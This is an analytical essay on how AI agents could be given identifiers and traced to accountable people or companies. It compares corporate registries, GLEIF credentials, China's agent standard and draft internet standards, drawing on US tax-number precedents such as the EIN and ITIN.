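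| Who is asking | Company number plus serial | Number from an outside issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Injured customer | Which company to complain to | The same, after a search of the issuer's register |
| Regulator | Which company to question, and whatever its list shows | All the agents a company has registered, and who built them if the register lists vendors |
| The company's own security staff | Which agent acted and who is in charge of it | Little more about their own agents, but who is behind an agent that contacts them |

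A company that assigns its own serials can also misuse them. After repeated complaints, the retailer could retire 0042 and restart the same agent as 0043, or it could use 0042 for fifty different agents. A regulator could forbid both practices and demand to see the list, but it would have to trust the retailer's records.

An outside issuer might not prevent this. If the retailer applied for a new number and described the old agent as new, the issuer would see only the application. To detect this, the issuer would have to inspect the software or compare complaints from before and after the change.

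### Microsoft's agent directory

Many companies already have a way to assign the serial numbers. Microsoft Entra, which organisations use to manage logins, has a product for agents called Entra Agent ID. Microsoft describes the product's registry as a central list of the agents within one organisation, and is merging the registry into a broader product called Agent 365.

Each registration can include the following fields, as Microsoft lists them:

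- a display name and a description of what the agent does
- an identifier for the user or app that created the registration
- the agent's own identifier
- the identifier of its "blueprint", the template behind agents of the same kind
- an agent card, which can include the provider, version, capabilities and skills

Semperis, a security company, says that a registration also needs the identifiers of the agent's owners. It can omit the agent's own identifier, and the registry then lists the agent without linking it to an Entra identity. Microsoft calls such agents "registry-only" and says they are not uncommon. Being listed in the registry therefore does not mean that an agent can prove its identity.

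Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes an agent's owner as its technical administrator. A separate *sponsor* is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether it still needs its access. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, which can be a person or a group. According to the software company Simform's reading of the documentation, the sponsor is by default whoever created the agent.

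A sponsor can disable an agent but cannot turn it back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. A shop manager who sponsors a refund agent could therefore stop it at once if it misbehaved, but would need an owner or administrator to restart it.

Microsoft's pages are less clear about what happens when a sponsor leaves. *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. But Microsoft also describes the transfer as a task in a workflow that the company has to configure, and Simform concludes that no transfer happens unless the company does so. Another Microsoft page says that the transfer happens even without the workflow, but nobody tells the manager, and the agent keeps its permissions.

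Whichever account is right, a company that has not set up the workflow may have agents that no current employee knows they are responsible for. Semperis describes two ways this can happen. If the company deletes a sponsor's account, the agent can become "unmanaged" and is included in a count on an overview page. If the company only disables the account, the agent still appears to have a sponsor and is left out of that count.

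The IRS has to wait for a company to report a new responsible party. Entra can name a replacement sooner because it stores who manages whom, but that person may never have heard of the agent.

Outsiders cannot use an Entra identifier to look up an agent, since the registry belongs to the company. But if the company put its own public number in front of it, a customer could quote the whole identifier in a complaint and the company's staff could find the agent. This would cost little extra for a company that already had the directory. Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, or $180,000 a year for a company that buys it for 1,000 employees, but that price also covers monitoring and security.

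### The Legal Entity Identifier

An EIN would be a poor public number for a company that trades abroad, because it belongs to one country's tax system. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), which GLEIF oversees, is an international alternative with a public register. GLEIF answers to a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions.

When an agent books a flight or transfers money for a company, the transaction looks ordinary from outside, as GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, points out. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds cryptographic credentials that prove who is using the number. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes to extend these to agents:

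1. The company holds a credential that proves its right to use its LEI.
2. Its chief financial officer holds another, which proves that role in the company.
3. The officer issues an "Agent Mandate Credential" to an agent that manages the company's cash. It specifies what the agent may do, with whom, up to what amount and until when.
4. The agent sends all three credentials with each payment instruction.
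5. The payment company checks the chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and pays only if the transaction is within its limits.

This is close to the serial number design, with proof added. The company creates its agents' credentials itself, and outsiders can trace each credential to the company. GLEIF considered having the cloud provider or a third party describe and vouch for an agent, but preferred that the company using the agent do this. A cloud provider's credential might lead only to an account on its platform, and a third party would be one more organisation for the counterparty to check.

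GLEIF's work on agents is mostly still at the design stage. Its paper outlines two pilot concepts, one for paying suppliers and one for buying data on business partners. The Bank for International Settlements tested the vLEI for sharing financial data across borders in Project Aperta, but the project did not focus on agents. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* mentions agents only as a possible later use.

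Others have begun to build on the idea. GLEIF (2025) reports that the runner-up in a vLEI hackathon was Agent-Anchor, which assigns vLEI identities to a company's agents. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), another draft for an internet standard, also describes a chain from a company through its officers to an agent.

Payment companies would need a standard way to check these chains, and none exists yet. GLEIF also has not decided whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent, or whether a person would have to issue a new credential each time. Requiring a person to issue each credential would be unworkable for a company whose agents start hundreds of sub-agents a day.

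### What NIST has asked and answered

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is considering some of the same questions. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should be fixed or vary with the task, and whether it should be tied to organisational boundaries. The last question is close to the choice between a serial number issued by a company and one issued outside it.

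NIST (2026) took comments on the paper until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. SpruceID, a digital identity company, responded that every working agent should have a unique identifier tied to the organisation that owns it and, through a chain of delegation, to a responsible legal person.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post published that August, similarly argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Companies can already do much of this for their own agents with existing protocols. This is harder for consumers' agents, because a business that receives a request from one has little control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a human.

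NIST also warns against letting an agent use an employee's account or a long-lived API key. It adds that relying heavily on human approval is a poor remedy, because people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

NIST continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the February paper used "AI". NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, runs the page. It has published a summary of the comments but is still collecting more, and has not yet settled the project's scope.

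### Agents in public bodies

Public bodies have a further difficulty when an agent from one needs information from another. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US Intelligence Community (the country's group of intelligence agencies), raised it on 10 August 2026 at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in Tampa. The headline of PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) overstates his post. His official biography, ODNI's *Douglas Cossa*, describes him as the main IT adviser to the Director of National Intelligence.

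Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports Cossa as saying that the government has no unified identity system for autonomous software across agencies. Agencies have been moving towards "zero trust", in which a network repeatedly checks every user and device and gives each as little access as possible. An agent that works independently may need broad access, which Cossa thought could be reconciled with zero trust only "if we start with a common identity system". His office planned to start testing an identity service that autumn.

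The article paraphrases Cossa, without quoting him directly, as saying that agents may need digital "birth certificates". A birth certificate records facts that don't change, and an agent's could record which agency created it and when. But Cossa also wanted an agent's identity to determine what it may do, and that can change from week to week. This would require something more like a staff pass, which the agency could alter or cancel.

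For an AI agent that worked only within one government agency's systems, a serial number from that agency would be enough. If an agent requested a file from another agency, the second agency would have to trust the first one's list. A common register would let both agencies check the same record, and the government could keep the register closed to the public.

Registration would have to be automatic. A US defence tool for building agents has created 100,000 "agent tools", according to AFCEA, a defence communications association. If each were an agent and took five minutes to register by hand, registering them all would take one clerk more than four years of full-time work. A central office could instead give each agency a prefix and let the agency's software assign the rest of each number, which would combine the two designs.

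### A refund agent that refuses too often

Suppose a British retailer accepts returns within 30 days and uses a refund agent that a vendor built and a cloud platform runs. Priya buys a kettle on 3 October and tries to return it, unused, on 12 October. The agent refuses because a recent update from the vendor has made it read 3/10 as 10 March, which would put her months past the deadline.

Priya knows where she bought the kettle, so she learns nothing from a number that identifies the retailer. The serial number is more useful because she can quote it when she complains. The retailer owes her the refund under its own returns policy, whichever firm caused the mistake. Its staff can look up 0042, see that the refusals began after the update, and contact the vendor.

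A regulator might have more trouble recognising a fault in the agent. Suppose the vendor supplies the same agent to 40 retailers, and it wrongly refuses 30 customers at each. Thirty complaints about one shop might look like ordinary bad service. A regulator who had all 1,200 could see that every customer had bought something in the first twelve days of a month, which suggests the agent is confusing days with months.

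With serial numbers, the agent identifiers in the complaints would start with 40 different company numbers, and the regulator would have to ask each retailer who built its agent. A number issued by an outside body might link the complaints, depending on what the issuer assigned it to.

| Number on the refusal | Firm it leads to first | How to find the others |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's number plus serial | Retailer | The retailer's records |
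| Outside number for this retailer's agent | Retailer | The register, if it lists the vendor and the platform |
| Outside number for the vendor's product | Vendor | The vendor's records of customers and hosts |
| Number from the cloud platform | Cloud platform | The platform's account records |

The vendor's product number would group all 1,200 complaints at once, but it would wrongly point to the vendor if the retailer had caused the problem. If the retailer had typed 3 days into its refund policy instead of 30, only its own customers would suffer, and the vendor would have nothing to fix. If the platform had given the agent an outdated copy of the orders, the regulator would need the platform's logs as well.

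GLEIF notes that if a company runs its agents in the cloud, the host may hold the agents' signing keys. A signed refusal would then show only that its sender had access to the key, and the sender might be the retailer's agent or an intruder on the platform.

More firms would be involved if the agent had approved the refund but the money had never arrived. In an analysis in GLEIF's paper, Thomas Hardjono of MIT counts five parties in a typical payment by an agent: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the payment company and the bank. He argues that their obligations are unclear by default.

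The vendor might not have to pay even if the fault were traced to it. Lawyers cited in the same paper expect courts to look first at the terms of service, which they expect to assign as much responsibility as possible to users. The retailer might have to refund 30 customers and have no claim against the vendor under its contract.

### When an outside number is worth the cost

For most company agents, the company's own number and a serial number would be enough. A supplier that receives an order needs the company's number to identify who will pay, and a mandate to confirm that the agent has authority to place the order. Even an agent that makes very large payments may not need a number issued by an outside body, because the bank mainly needs to know whether the company authorized the payment.

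A number issued by an outside body is most useful for an agent that a vendor sells to many companies. The vendor could register the product once, and each of the 40 retailers could show the product's number next to its own. Priya would still complain to the shop, but a regulator could connect her complaint with the other 1,199 about the same product. One registration would cost far less than 40, and the retailers would not have to report the vendor's updates.

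An outside number could also be worthwhile for a few agents that are likely to stay in use after their company stops owning them. For example, an insurer might sell a business in which an agent handles claims that run for 20 years. A serial number based on the old insurer's number would then lead claimants to the wrong company, while an outside number could stay the same and point to the buyer.

If a regulator suspended an agent, its company would have a reason to bring it back under another serial number. An outside issuer could refuse to give it one, but would have to check whether a supposedly new agent was the suspended one. Checking every agent that answers customers' emails would be too expensive, but the check might be justified for an agent that had wrongly refused thousands of insurance claims.

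## Who issues the numbers, and who numbers foreign agents

An outside body has to issue any outside number, and a body set up to serve one country may not be able to register agents whose owners live in another. The United States had a similar problem with foreign taxpayers and created a second personal number, the ITIN, in 1996 to solve it.

### Why the IRS created the ITIN

The Social Security Administration generally reserved SSNs for citizens and foreigners with permission to work. A foreigner who had never worked in the United States might still have to file a US tax return, but had no number to put on it. The IRS's *Final Regs on Taxpayer Identification Numbers for Aliens* (1996) introduced the ITIN for these people, and the agency began taking applications that July.

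The same rules required more foreigners to have a tax number. Until then, foreigners with no US business income and no office or paying agent in the country did not have to give one. For returns filed after the end of 1996, every foreigner who filed a return or claimed a refund had to give a number. The IRS said it could not identify taxpayers efficiently or process their returns effectively without numbers.

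Some people who commented on the ITIN proposal wanted the Social Security Administration, rather than the IRS, to issue the number to applicants who were not eligible for an SSN. Others suggested that the immigration service and US consulates issue it together with a visa. Either plan would have used an office that was already examining the applicant's documents. The IRS rejected both because the number was for tax only. It argued that the public would more easily accept that an ITIN implied nothing about a person's immigration status or right to work if the tax agency was the sole issuer. The other agencies agreed.

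A second issuer is therefore likely to appear when some of the people who must have a number aren't eligible for one from the first issuer. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting them or by persuading the first issuer to accept them. The EIN never needed a second issuer because the IRS gives EINs to both domestic and foreign entities. The 1996 rules allowed the IRS to set aside a class of EINs for foreigners, but the IRS would still issue them.

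Foreigners who cannot get an SSN from the Social Security Administration can use an ITIN whether they live abroad or in the United States. The ITIN is often thought of as a number only for those abroad, and the IRS records its holders as living abroad by default, but it changes that status for a holder who lives in the United States. A second number for agents should likewise be open to any agent that must have a number and cannot get the usual one, including a resident one that lacks the right documents.

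### An agent run from abroad

Suppose a new US law required shops to ask every agent that buys something for a number, and the US issuer registered agents only for people with an SSN and companies with an EIN. Rafael, who lives in São Paulo, has neither, so he could not get a number for the agent he uses to buy used camera lenses from shops in several countries. Estonia would have the same problem if its shops had to demand an agent code, since each code would belong to someone with an Estonian personal code.

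The United States could exempt foreign agents, but then anyone who wanted to avoid registration could run an agent from abroad, or pretend to. It could open the ordinary register to foreigners, in which case the issuer's staff would have to judge identity documents from all over the world. It could create a separate issuer for foreigners, as it did for taxpayers. Or it could accept a number that Rafael's agent already had from a Brazilian issuer.

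Accepting foreign numbers would be more useful for agents than for taxpayers. A foreign investor might deal with the IRS once a year and can wait weeks for an ITIN, but Rafael's agent could visit shops in 30 countries in one afternoon. If each country required its own number, Rafael would have to file 30 applications before the agent could buy a lens, and report any change of address 30 times.

The law would also have to define a foreign agent. Rafael is in Brazil, but his agent might use a model from a Californian company, run on a server in Ireland and buy from a shop in Ohio. The server's location is a poor test, because a cloud company can move the agent to another country without telling him. The shop mainly needs to be able to reach Rafael if something goes wrong. An agent should therefore count as foreign if the person responsible for it is abroad, wherever the software runs.

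US authorities would have little power over Rafael himself, but they could require the shop to refuse his agent. The IRS has similar leverage over a foreigner who wants a refund. Refusal would not stop an agent that doesn't need the other party's cooperation, such as one that sends abusive emails to strangers.

Who issues the number would also affect how people interpret it. If a security agency numbered foreign agents, shops might assume that it had vetted them. The IRS wanted to prevent a similar misunderstanding about the ITIN. An issuer of agent numbers could follow its example by using the number only to identify agents and letting other bodies decide what those agents may do.

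### Acceptance agents

An issuer in the United States would find it hard to examine Rafael's identity card. The IRS deals with this problem through *acceptance agents*, organisations that have a written agreement with the agency to help foreigners apply for tax numbers. Banks, colleges and federal agencies can take on the role, and the IRS can authorise others. Many of these organisations have already seen the passports of their foreign customers or students.

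The agreement determines how much of the work an acceptance agent does. Some just forward the applicant's form and documents to the IRS. Others examine the documents and send the form with a certificate stating that they have no reason to believe the documents are incomplete or inaccurate. The IRS then generally does not see the documents, but it can demand them and can check periodically that the organisation is keeping to the agreement.

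Some commenters wanted acceptance agents only to forward paperwork, so that nobody could blame a bank for an applicant's mistake. The IRS instead promised not to hold acceptance agents responsible for such mistakes if they exercised due diligence. It can end its agreement with those that do not. An acceptance agent must have an EIN and show that it has the resources to do the work. Applicants give up some tax confidentiality, but only so that the acceptance agent and the IRS can discuss the number or a change in the applicant's foreign status.

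Banks and colleges can check applicants' documents, but only the IRS issues ITINs. So it can compare an application from a bank in Miami with one from a college in Boston and notice that both are for the same person.

An issuer of agent numbers could use the same arrangement. Several organisations already know something about Rafael or his agent, though none knows everything:

| Who could do the check | What it probably knows | What it may not know |
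|---|---|---|
| Rafael's bank | Who he is and where he lives | Which agent is his |
| His AI provider | Which account runs the agent | Whether the name on the account is real |
| A shopping platform | What the agent has bought before | Who he is, beyond a payment card |
| A Brazilian agent register, if one existed | Who he is and which agent is his | Whether the agent has caused trouble abroad |

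The bank and the AI provider could do the job together. The bank would confirm Rafael's identity, and the provider would confirm that the agent runs on his account. Chan and colleagues call these two steps identity binding.

An AI provider, however, would have a conflict of interest. A college gains little when a student gets an ITIN, but an AI provider could lose business if shops turned away its customers' agents for lacking a number. A US issuer would also find it hard to inspect records in São Paulo. It could restrict itself to banks with a US branch, or to banks whose home regulator had agreed to inspect them on its behalf, but either limit would exclude some honest applicants.

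### Four designs and their official status

Four designs for issuing agent numbers divide this work in different ways. Only the Chinese one has a government behind it.

On 26 June 2026, China announced GB/Z 185-2026, a series of national standards on how agents connect to each other. The series gives each agent an identity code, which *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) compares to an ID card. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, an analysis for European companies, describes the seven documents in the series as guidance. China's standards agency plans to make the parts on identity codes mandatory after pilot organisations have tested them.

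Chinese authorities have moved quickly. PlusStd's catalogue entry *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) dates the part on identity codes to 22 May, a month before the announcement. Two weeks before 22 May, three government departments called for wider use of standards for connecting agents, Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. By late July, registration providers had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in important industries, according to the state broadcaster's report in Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

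The Agent Identity Registry is one person's proposal. Drake (2026) submitted the latest version, *Agent Identity Registry System*, in October to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one. It will expire in April 2027 unless he updates it. An earlier proposal for registering agents, *Agent Identity Managenment* [sic], has already expired. Drake also runs 1id.com, a trial registrar for his system, and the two services he lists as accepting its identities.

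A rival draft, DNSid, would identify agents by internet domain names. It comes from Innovation Labs, a division of the domain company Identity Digital. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the basic protocols of the internet and had just left Google, became an adviser to the project in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*). Domain Name Wire (2026) lists five other advisers, including a former chief technology officer of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. Cerf's support has brought the project attention, but the draft (Ihsanullah, 2026, *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*) is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted. This version expires on 31 December 2026.

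ERC-8004, the blockchain standard that Xiong and colleagues studied, comes from Ethereum's developer community. It has no government backing, but people already use it on a large scale.

| Design | Where the owner applies | What the issuer checks | Number | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | A registration provider | The agent | A code with several levels | An account with credentials and a status |
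| Agent Identity Registry | Any accredited registrar | A cryptographic key, and sometimes the device that holds it | "id-" and 20 random consonants | Keys and devices, but no contact details |
| ERC-8004 | A program on a blockchain | Almost nothing | A serial number on that blockchain | The owner's wallet and a link to a description |
| DNSid | A domain registrar, or nobody if the owner has a domain | Whatever the registrar checks | A domain name | Links to the agent's keys, status and history |

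### What each issuer would check

In China, an agent's owner applies to a registration provider. The provider verifies the agent, opens an account, assigns a code and issues credentials, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The ministry's account does not specify what evidence the provider needs or whether an owner abroad can apply.

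If the codes become mandatory, foreign owners will need to know who can issue them. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need an identifier that follows the Chinese standard. If no provider accepted Rafael's Brazilian documents, he couldn't get the identifier his agent would need to buy a lens in Shanghai. The United States closed the same kind of gap with the ITIN.

Under Drake's proposal, a registrar would check how well the agent's cryptographic key is protected. He sorts keys into five trust tiers:

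- **Sovereign:** a security chip built into a computer protects the key.
- **Portable:** the key is on a physical smart card or security token.
- **Enclave:** the key is in a protected part of a device's hardware.
- **Virtual:** a cloud service or similar infrastructure protects the key.
- **Declared:** the key is ordinary software, with no special protection.

In the sovereign and portable tiers, each chip or token can support only one identity in its lifetime. Someone who wanted a thousand such agents to post fake reviews would need a thousand devices. The other three tiers have no such limit, because an owner or cloud company can create as many keys as it likes. A shop that offered one discount per agent could therefore limit the offer to agents in the top two tiers.

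This defends against mass registration better than ERC-8004 does, but it limits devices rather than people, so a student with one laptop could register one sovereign agent and a company with 10,000 office computers could register 10,000. The buyer of a used laptop also could not register an agent with its security chip if the previous owner had already done so.

A DNSid owner needs a domain name, which many companies already have. The person or organisation that registered the domain is accountable for the agent. Ihsanullah rules out chains in which one agent is accountable for another. But if Rafael's agent runs on a platform that uses its own domain, the platform is the accountable party, and only its internal records link the agent to him. The draft also leaves others to judge whether a domain's owner is trustworthy.

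None of the three unofficial designs has a nationality rule, so all of them would accept Rafael's agent as readily as an American's. They avoid the gap by requiring little information about the owner, so the number would help a shop in Ohio recognise his agent on its next visit but might not help the shop find Rafael. The US law in this example would therefore need an additional check, such as a certificate from his bank.

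### The number and the record

The first digit of an ITIN shows what kind of number it is, but Drake's identifiers contain no sign of the issuer, the date or the kind of agent. They have no vowels, so they cannot spell words, and no digits, so they cannot resemble dates or phone numbers. The registry would also reject any with an obvious pattern, such as the same letter three times in a row. He worries that if some identifiers looked attractive, people would register thousands of agents just to keep the best ones.

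There are 19^20 possible identifiers, or about 3.76 × 10^25, before the registry removes those with patterns. A shop would have to look up an agent's record to learn which registrar is responsible for the agent. The record would not contain the owner's contact details. The registrar may have them, but only if it decides to collect them or the law requires it to.

China uses a multi-level code for agents and a separate numbering scheme for humanoid robots. Each robot's code has 29 digits, and passers-by can scan it with a phone to see the manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). A technical committee under the industry ministry led the project, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). The management platform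 is meant to track each robot from manufacture to recycling.

This is a real example of different numbers for different classes of machine, and the reason is sensible. A robot leaves a factory once and has one body, so a code based on its manufacture stays accurate, but an agent can move to new hardware or use a new model. A robot running a registered agent might need one code for the body and another for the agent, so the owner could replace the agent without renumbering the body.

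Domain names are easier to read than random consonants, but their owners can lose them. If Rafael stopped paying for a domain, a stranger could register it and receive complaints about his old agent. Drake rejects domain names as identifiers for this reason. Ihsanullah's solution is a permanent log of who was accountable for the agent, which keys it used and when someone revoked or retired it. An investigator could then look up who was accountable on the day of a purchase. This would work only if the log's operator maintained it for long enough.

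Identity Digital also has a commercial interest in DNSid. It describes itself as the operator of the world's largest portfolio of top-level domains, the endings of web addresses (Identity Digital, 2026). The draft recommends a separate domain for each agent as the best way to keep their owners' responsibilities apart, and more agents with their own domains would mean more sales. However, the draft lets a company name all its agents under a domain it already owns, which need not cost anything extra.

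### Who can cancel a number

The designs differ most over what happens when an agent misbehaves. A Chinese registration provider can suspend, reactivate or revoke a code. Under DNSid, the accountable person or organisation can revoke an agent's identity. Under Drake's proposal, no registrar, registry or oversight body could revoke an identity. Only the agent, using its own key, could declare that it had stopped operating, and its record would remain.

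Drake wants to prevent anyone from switching off an agent's identity by administrative order. This could protect a journalist's agent if the government disliked what the agent published. But a fraudster's agent would also keep a valid number. Shops could refuse that agent, but each would first have to learn about the fraud from another source, because Drake excludes information about behaviour from the registry.

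One compromise is to follow the tax system, where the IRS can change the status recorded for an SSN without changing the number. An agent issuer could likewise keep every number on record, never reuse it, and mark it as suspended when necessary, with the reason and the name of the authority that ordered the suspension. A shop in another country could then decide whether to respect it. China can suspend and reactivate a code, which is close to this, although shops abroad would need access to the record.

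### One issuer or several

Having several issuers is useful because each can check what it understands. The Social Security Administration checks citizenship and permission to work, while the IRS checks whether someone needs a number for tax purposes. A Brazilian issuer would be better than an American one at spotting a forged Brazilian identity card.

With several issuers, the data also doesn't all have to be kept in one place. In Drake's design, the central registry would record which devices support an agent, and the registrar would hold any contact details, so a thief who broke into one would not get everything. If a registrar closed, its customers could move to another and keep their numbers.

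Duplicate numbers are a disadvantage, and the United States limits them by assigning each of its two issuers a different group of people, so an applicant cannot choose the easier office. Registrars that compete for the same customers do not divide applicants this way.

Competition would favor the registrar with the weakest checks. Suppose one registrar requires a passport and takes three days to issue a number, while another requires only an email address and takes three seconds. If shops treat both registrars' numbers alike, most agent owners will choose the faster one, and the careful registrar will have to relax its checks or lose business.

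Even if every registrar were careful, dishonest applicants could keep trying. Say each registrar rejects 90% of fraudulent applications, and its mistakes are independent of the others'. A fraudster who applies to ten of them has a

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

chance of getting at least one number, compared with 10% from a single registrar. In practice the registrars would tend to miss the same forgeries, so the real figure would be lower. They could reduce it further by sharing their refusals, but this would mean pooling some of the data that they had kept apart.

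Drake admits that a dishonest registrar could invent evidence of hardware. The central registry would detect two agents claiming the same chip, but not a chip that a registrar had made up. He proposes auditing registrars, revoking the accreditation of dishonest ones, and letting each counterparty choose which registrars to trust. He expects some counterparties to prefer registrars in their own country. If US shops did this, Rafael would again need a US registrar willing to accept him.

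Drake's registrars would compete but share one registry. He insists on a single registry because two could each accept the same chip, giving its owner two identities. The *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) proposes a similar structure, with registrars below a central "Root" and a committee that takes part in governance. ERC-8004 has no shared registry across blockchains, so an agent can have a different number on each.

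If several organizations issued identifiers to agents, a restaurant could use them to enforce a limit of one table per person only if the issuers could tell when two applications came from the same owner. The issuers would need either a shared list of owners or a way to query each other's lists. A worldwide list of everyone who owns an agent would be a tempting target for thieves and governments. National lists would be less dangerous, but would miss someone who registered in two countries under different documents.

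A single country would probably do best with one issuer and many organisations to do the checking, as with the ITIN. The issuer would assign every number and search for duplicates. Banks and other approved bodies would examine documents, and would lose their approval if they did it badly. Rafael's bank could vouch for him, and the issuer could give his agent an ordinary number and record that its owner lives in Brazil. A separate series for foreign agents would add little and would make it easy for shops to refuse them all.

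The simplest solution would be for each country to accept numbers from foreign issuers whose checks it trusted. Rafael would then need only a Brazilian number, and the US issuer would deal only with owners from countries without an acceptable register. Governments may not trust each other enough for this. China is already preparing translations of its standard and plans to promote it in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, according to Yicai. If the United States set up a different system and neither country accepted the other's numbers, an agent that bought lenses in both Ohio and Shanghai would need two numbers.

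## The person who answers for the agent

A shop that looks up an agent's number after a bad transaction needs to find someone it can hold to account, whichever body issued the number. The IRS has the same need when a company files a suspicious tax return. It relies on the responsible party, the individual an EIN applicant must name.

### The responsible-party rule

Until 2019, a company applying for an EIN could name another company as its responsible party. A holding company could use its own EIN to get one for each subsidiary, and the subsidiaries' records might then lead only to the holding company. In March of that year, the IRS (2019) announced that from 13 May the responsible party would have to be an individual with an SSN or ITIN. Foreigners who cannot get either number, such as Ana in Lisbon, can still apply without one.

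The responsible party must also manage the entity's money and assets, directly or indirectly, according to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*. The responsible party is usually the principal officer for a corporation and the executor for a dead person's estate. A child who benefits from a trust but cannot direct it does not qualify.

A *nominee* does not qualify as the responsible party. A nominee is someone who has limited authority to act for an entity during its formation and little or no control over its assets. An employee of a firm that sets up companies for clients might be one. An entity that has listed a nominee must replace the entry with the real responsible party and report any later change within 60 days.

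The duty to report changes comes from the IRS's *Updating of Employer Identification Numbers* (2013), a regulation that has applied since January 2014. The IRS wanted to reach the right person quickly about a tax problem, and to stop people from using nominees to hide who controlled an entity's income and assets. Some commenters complained about the burden, and one thought the cost could exceed $100 million. The IRS replied that reporting a change would take about 15 minutes, because an entity always knows who its responsible party is. A company may know less about its agents, which can keep running after the employee who set them up has left.

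The IRS expected the 2019 change to make the process more secure and transparent. It had promised the change to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the agency. TIGTA's *Actions Are Needed to Reduce the Risk of Fraudulent Use* (2018) describes how auditors in early 2017 saw large numbers of applications from the same internet addresses, apparently from people getting round the limit of one EIN a day per responsible party.

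Federal, state, local and tribal bodies and the military are exempt. The announcement gives no reason, but a government department is easy to find and continues to exist when its head leaves.

### What the auditors found

In 2021, the IRS called its data on responsible parties "often outdated or incorrect" (*Businesses, charities, others with Employer Identification Numbers must update responsible party information*). It planned to write to about 100,000 EIN holders whose entries looked out of date.

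TIGTA's *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025) gives more detail:

- More than 126,000 EINs issued between June 2019 and December 2023 had another EIN as the responsible party, which the new rule forbids.
- The IRS issued 1,545 EINs between 2018 and 2023 to taxpayers whom its own records already listed as dead.
- Nine SSNs accounted for 10,271 EINs over the same period, an average of about 1,140 each.
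- The IRS issued 8,206 EINs in breach of the daily limit, which it was planning to raise from one to ten.

The 126,000 are about 0.4% of the roughly 34 million EINs issued in that period. The online system had rejected such entries since May 2019. In the sample the IRS checked, employees had created or updated every faulty record after receiving a form or tax return, and staff had conflicting instructions. An agent register would need to apply its rule to corrections as well as new applications.

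These counts cover only mistakes a computer can find. A living nominee with a valid SSN would pass every test. The online system also has the lowest of three identity assurance levels, which does not require linking the applicant to a real-life identity. Someone who knows another person's name and SSN might therefore be able to name that person without their knowledge. TIGTA recommended the next level up, and the IRS agreed to adopt it if its own yearly evaluation supports the change.

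The identity check behind the personal number may itself be weak. Many ITIN applicants show their documents to a certifying acceptance agent instead of the IRS, but the IRS had not completed an on-site review of any of these agents since September 2019, according to TIGTA's *Assessment of the IRS's Individual Taxpayer Identification Number Program* (2026).

The IRS's main business file can hold only one related taxpayer number for an estate, and the IRS chose to store the dead person's SSN rather than the executor's. In 2018, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration counted more than 4.4 million estates and trusts whose entries lacked the responsible party's number. An agent register should have separate fields for who owns an agent and who answers for it, since these may be different people.

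### A chain that ends in a person

Under an equivalent rule for agents, every chain of agents and companies would have to end in a named human or an existing legal person, such as a company or public body. An agent could never be the responsible party for another agent or for a company.

If the chain of responsibility ends at a company, the register doesn't have to store a second copy of the responsible party's name, which could go out of date. But the company must have a human in charge. *Human Indignity* (2018) cites the law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can put an algorithm in control of a limited liability company under existing law. An agent could then run the company that owns it, and an investigator would trace the agent to the company and the company back to the agent. The issuer should accept a company as the end of the chain only if the company's own record names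 a human who controls it.

Suppose Laura controls a company in Denver that rents out holiday flats. The company's agent deals with guests and starts a sub-agent to collect late payments. The sub-agent emails a guest, Omar, and threatens him with the police over a bill he has already paid. Omar gives the identifier on the email to a consumer agency, and an investigator tries to trace it to Laura.

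| Step | Record needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent to agent | The deployer's list of sub-agents | Another firm's agent did the work, and nobody recorded who had passed it on |
| Agent to company | The agent register | The company has sold the agent, or a thief has used its key |
| Company to Laura | The IRS's record for the EIN | Laura was a nominee, or has left the company |
| Laura's number to Laura | The identity check behind her SSN | Someone else used her name and SSN |

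If each of the four records is right 95% of the time and the errors are unrelated, the investigator will reach the right person in about 81% of cases (0.95^4). Two more layers of sub-agents would reduce this to 74%. Long chains of delegation therefore need either more accurate records than short ones or a copy of the company's number in every sub-agent's entry, which would let the investigator skip the layers between.

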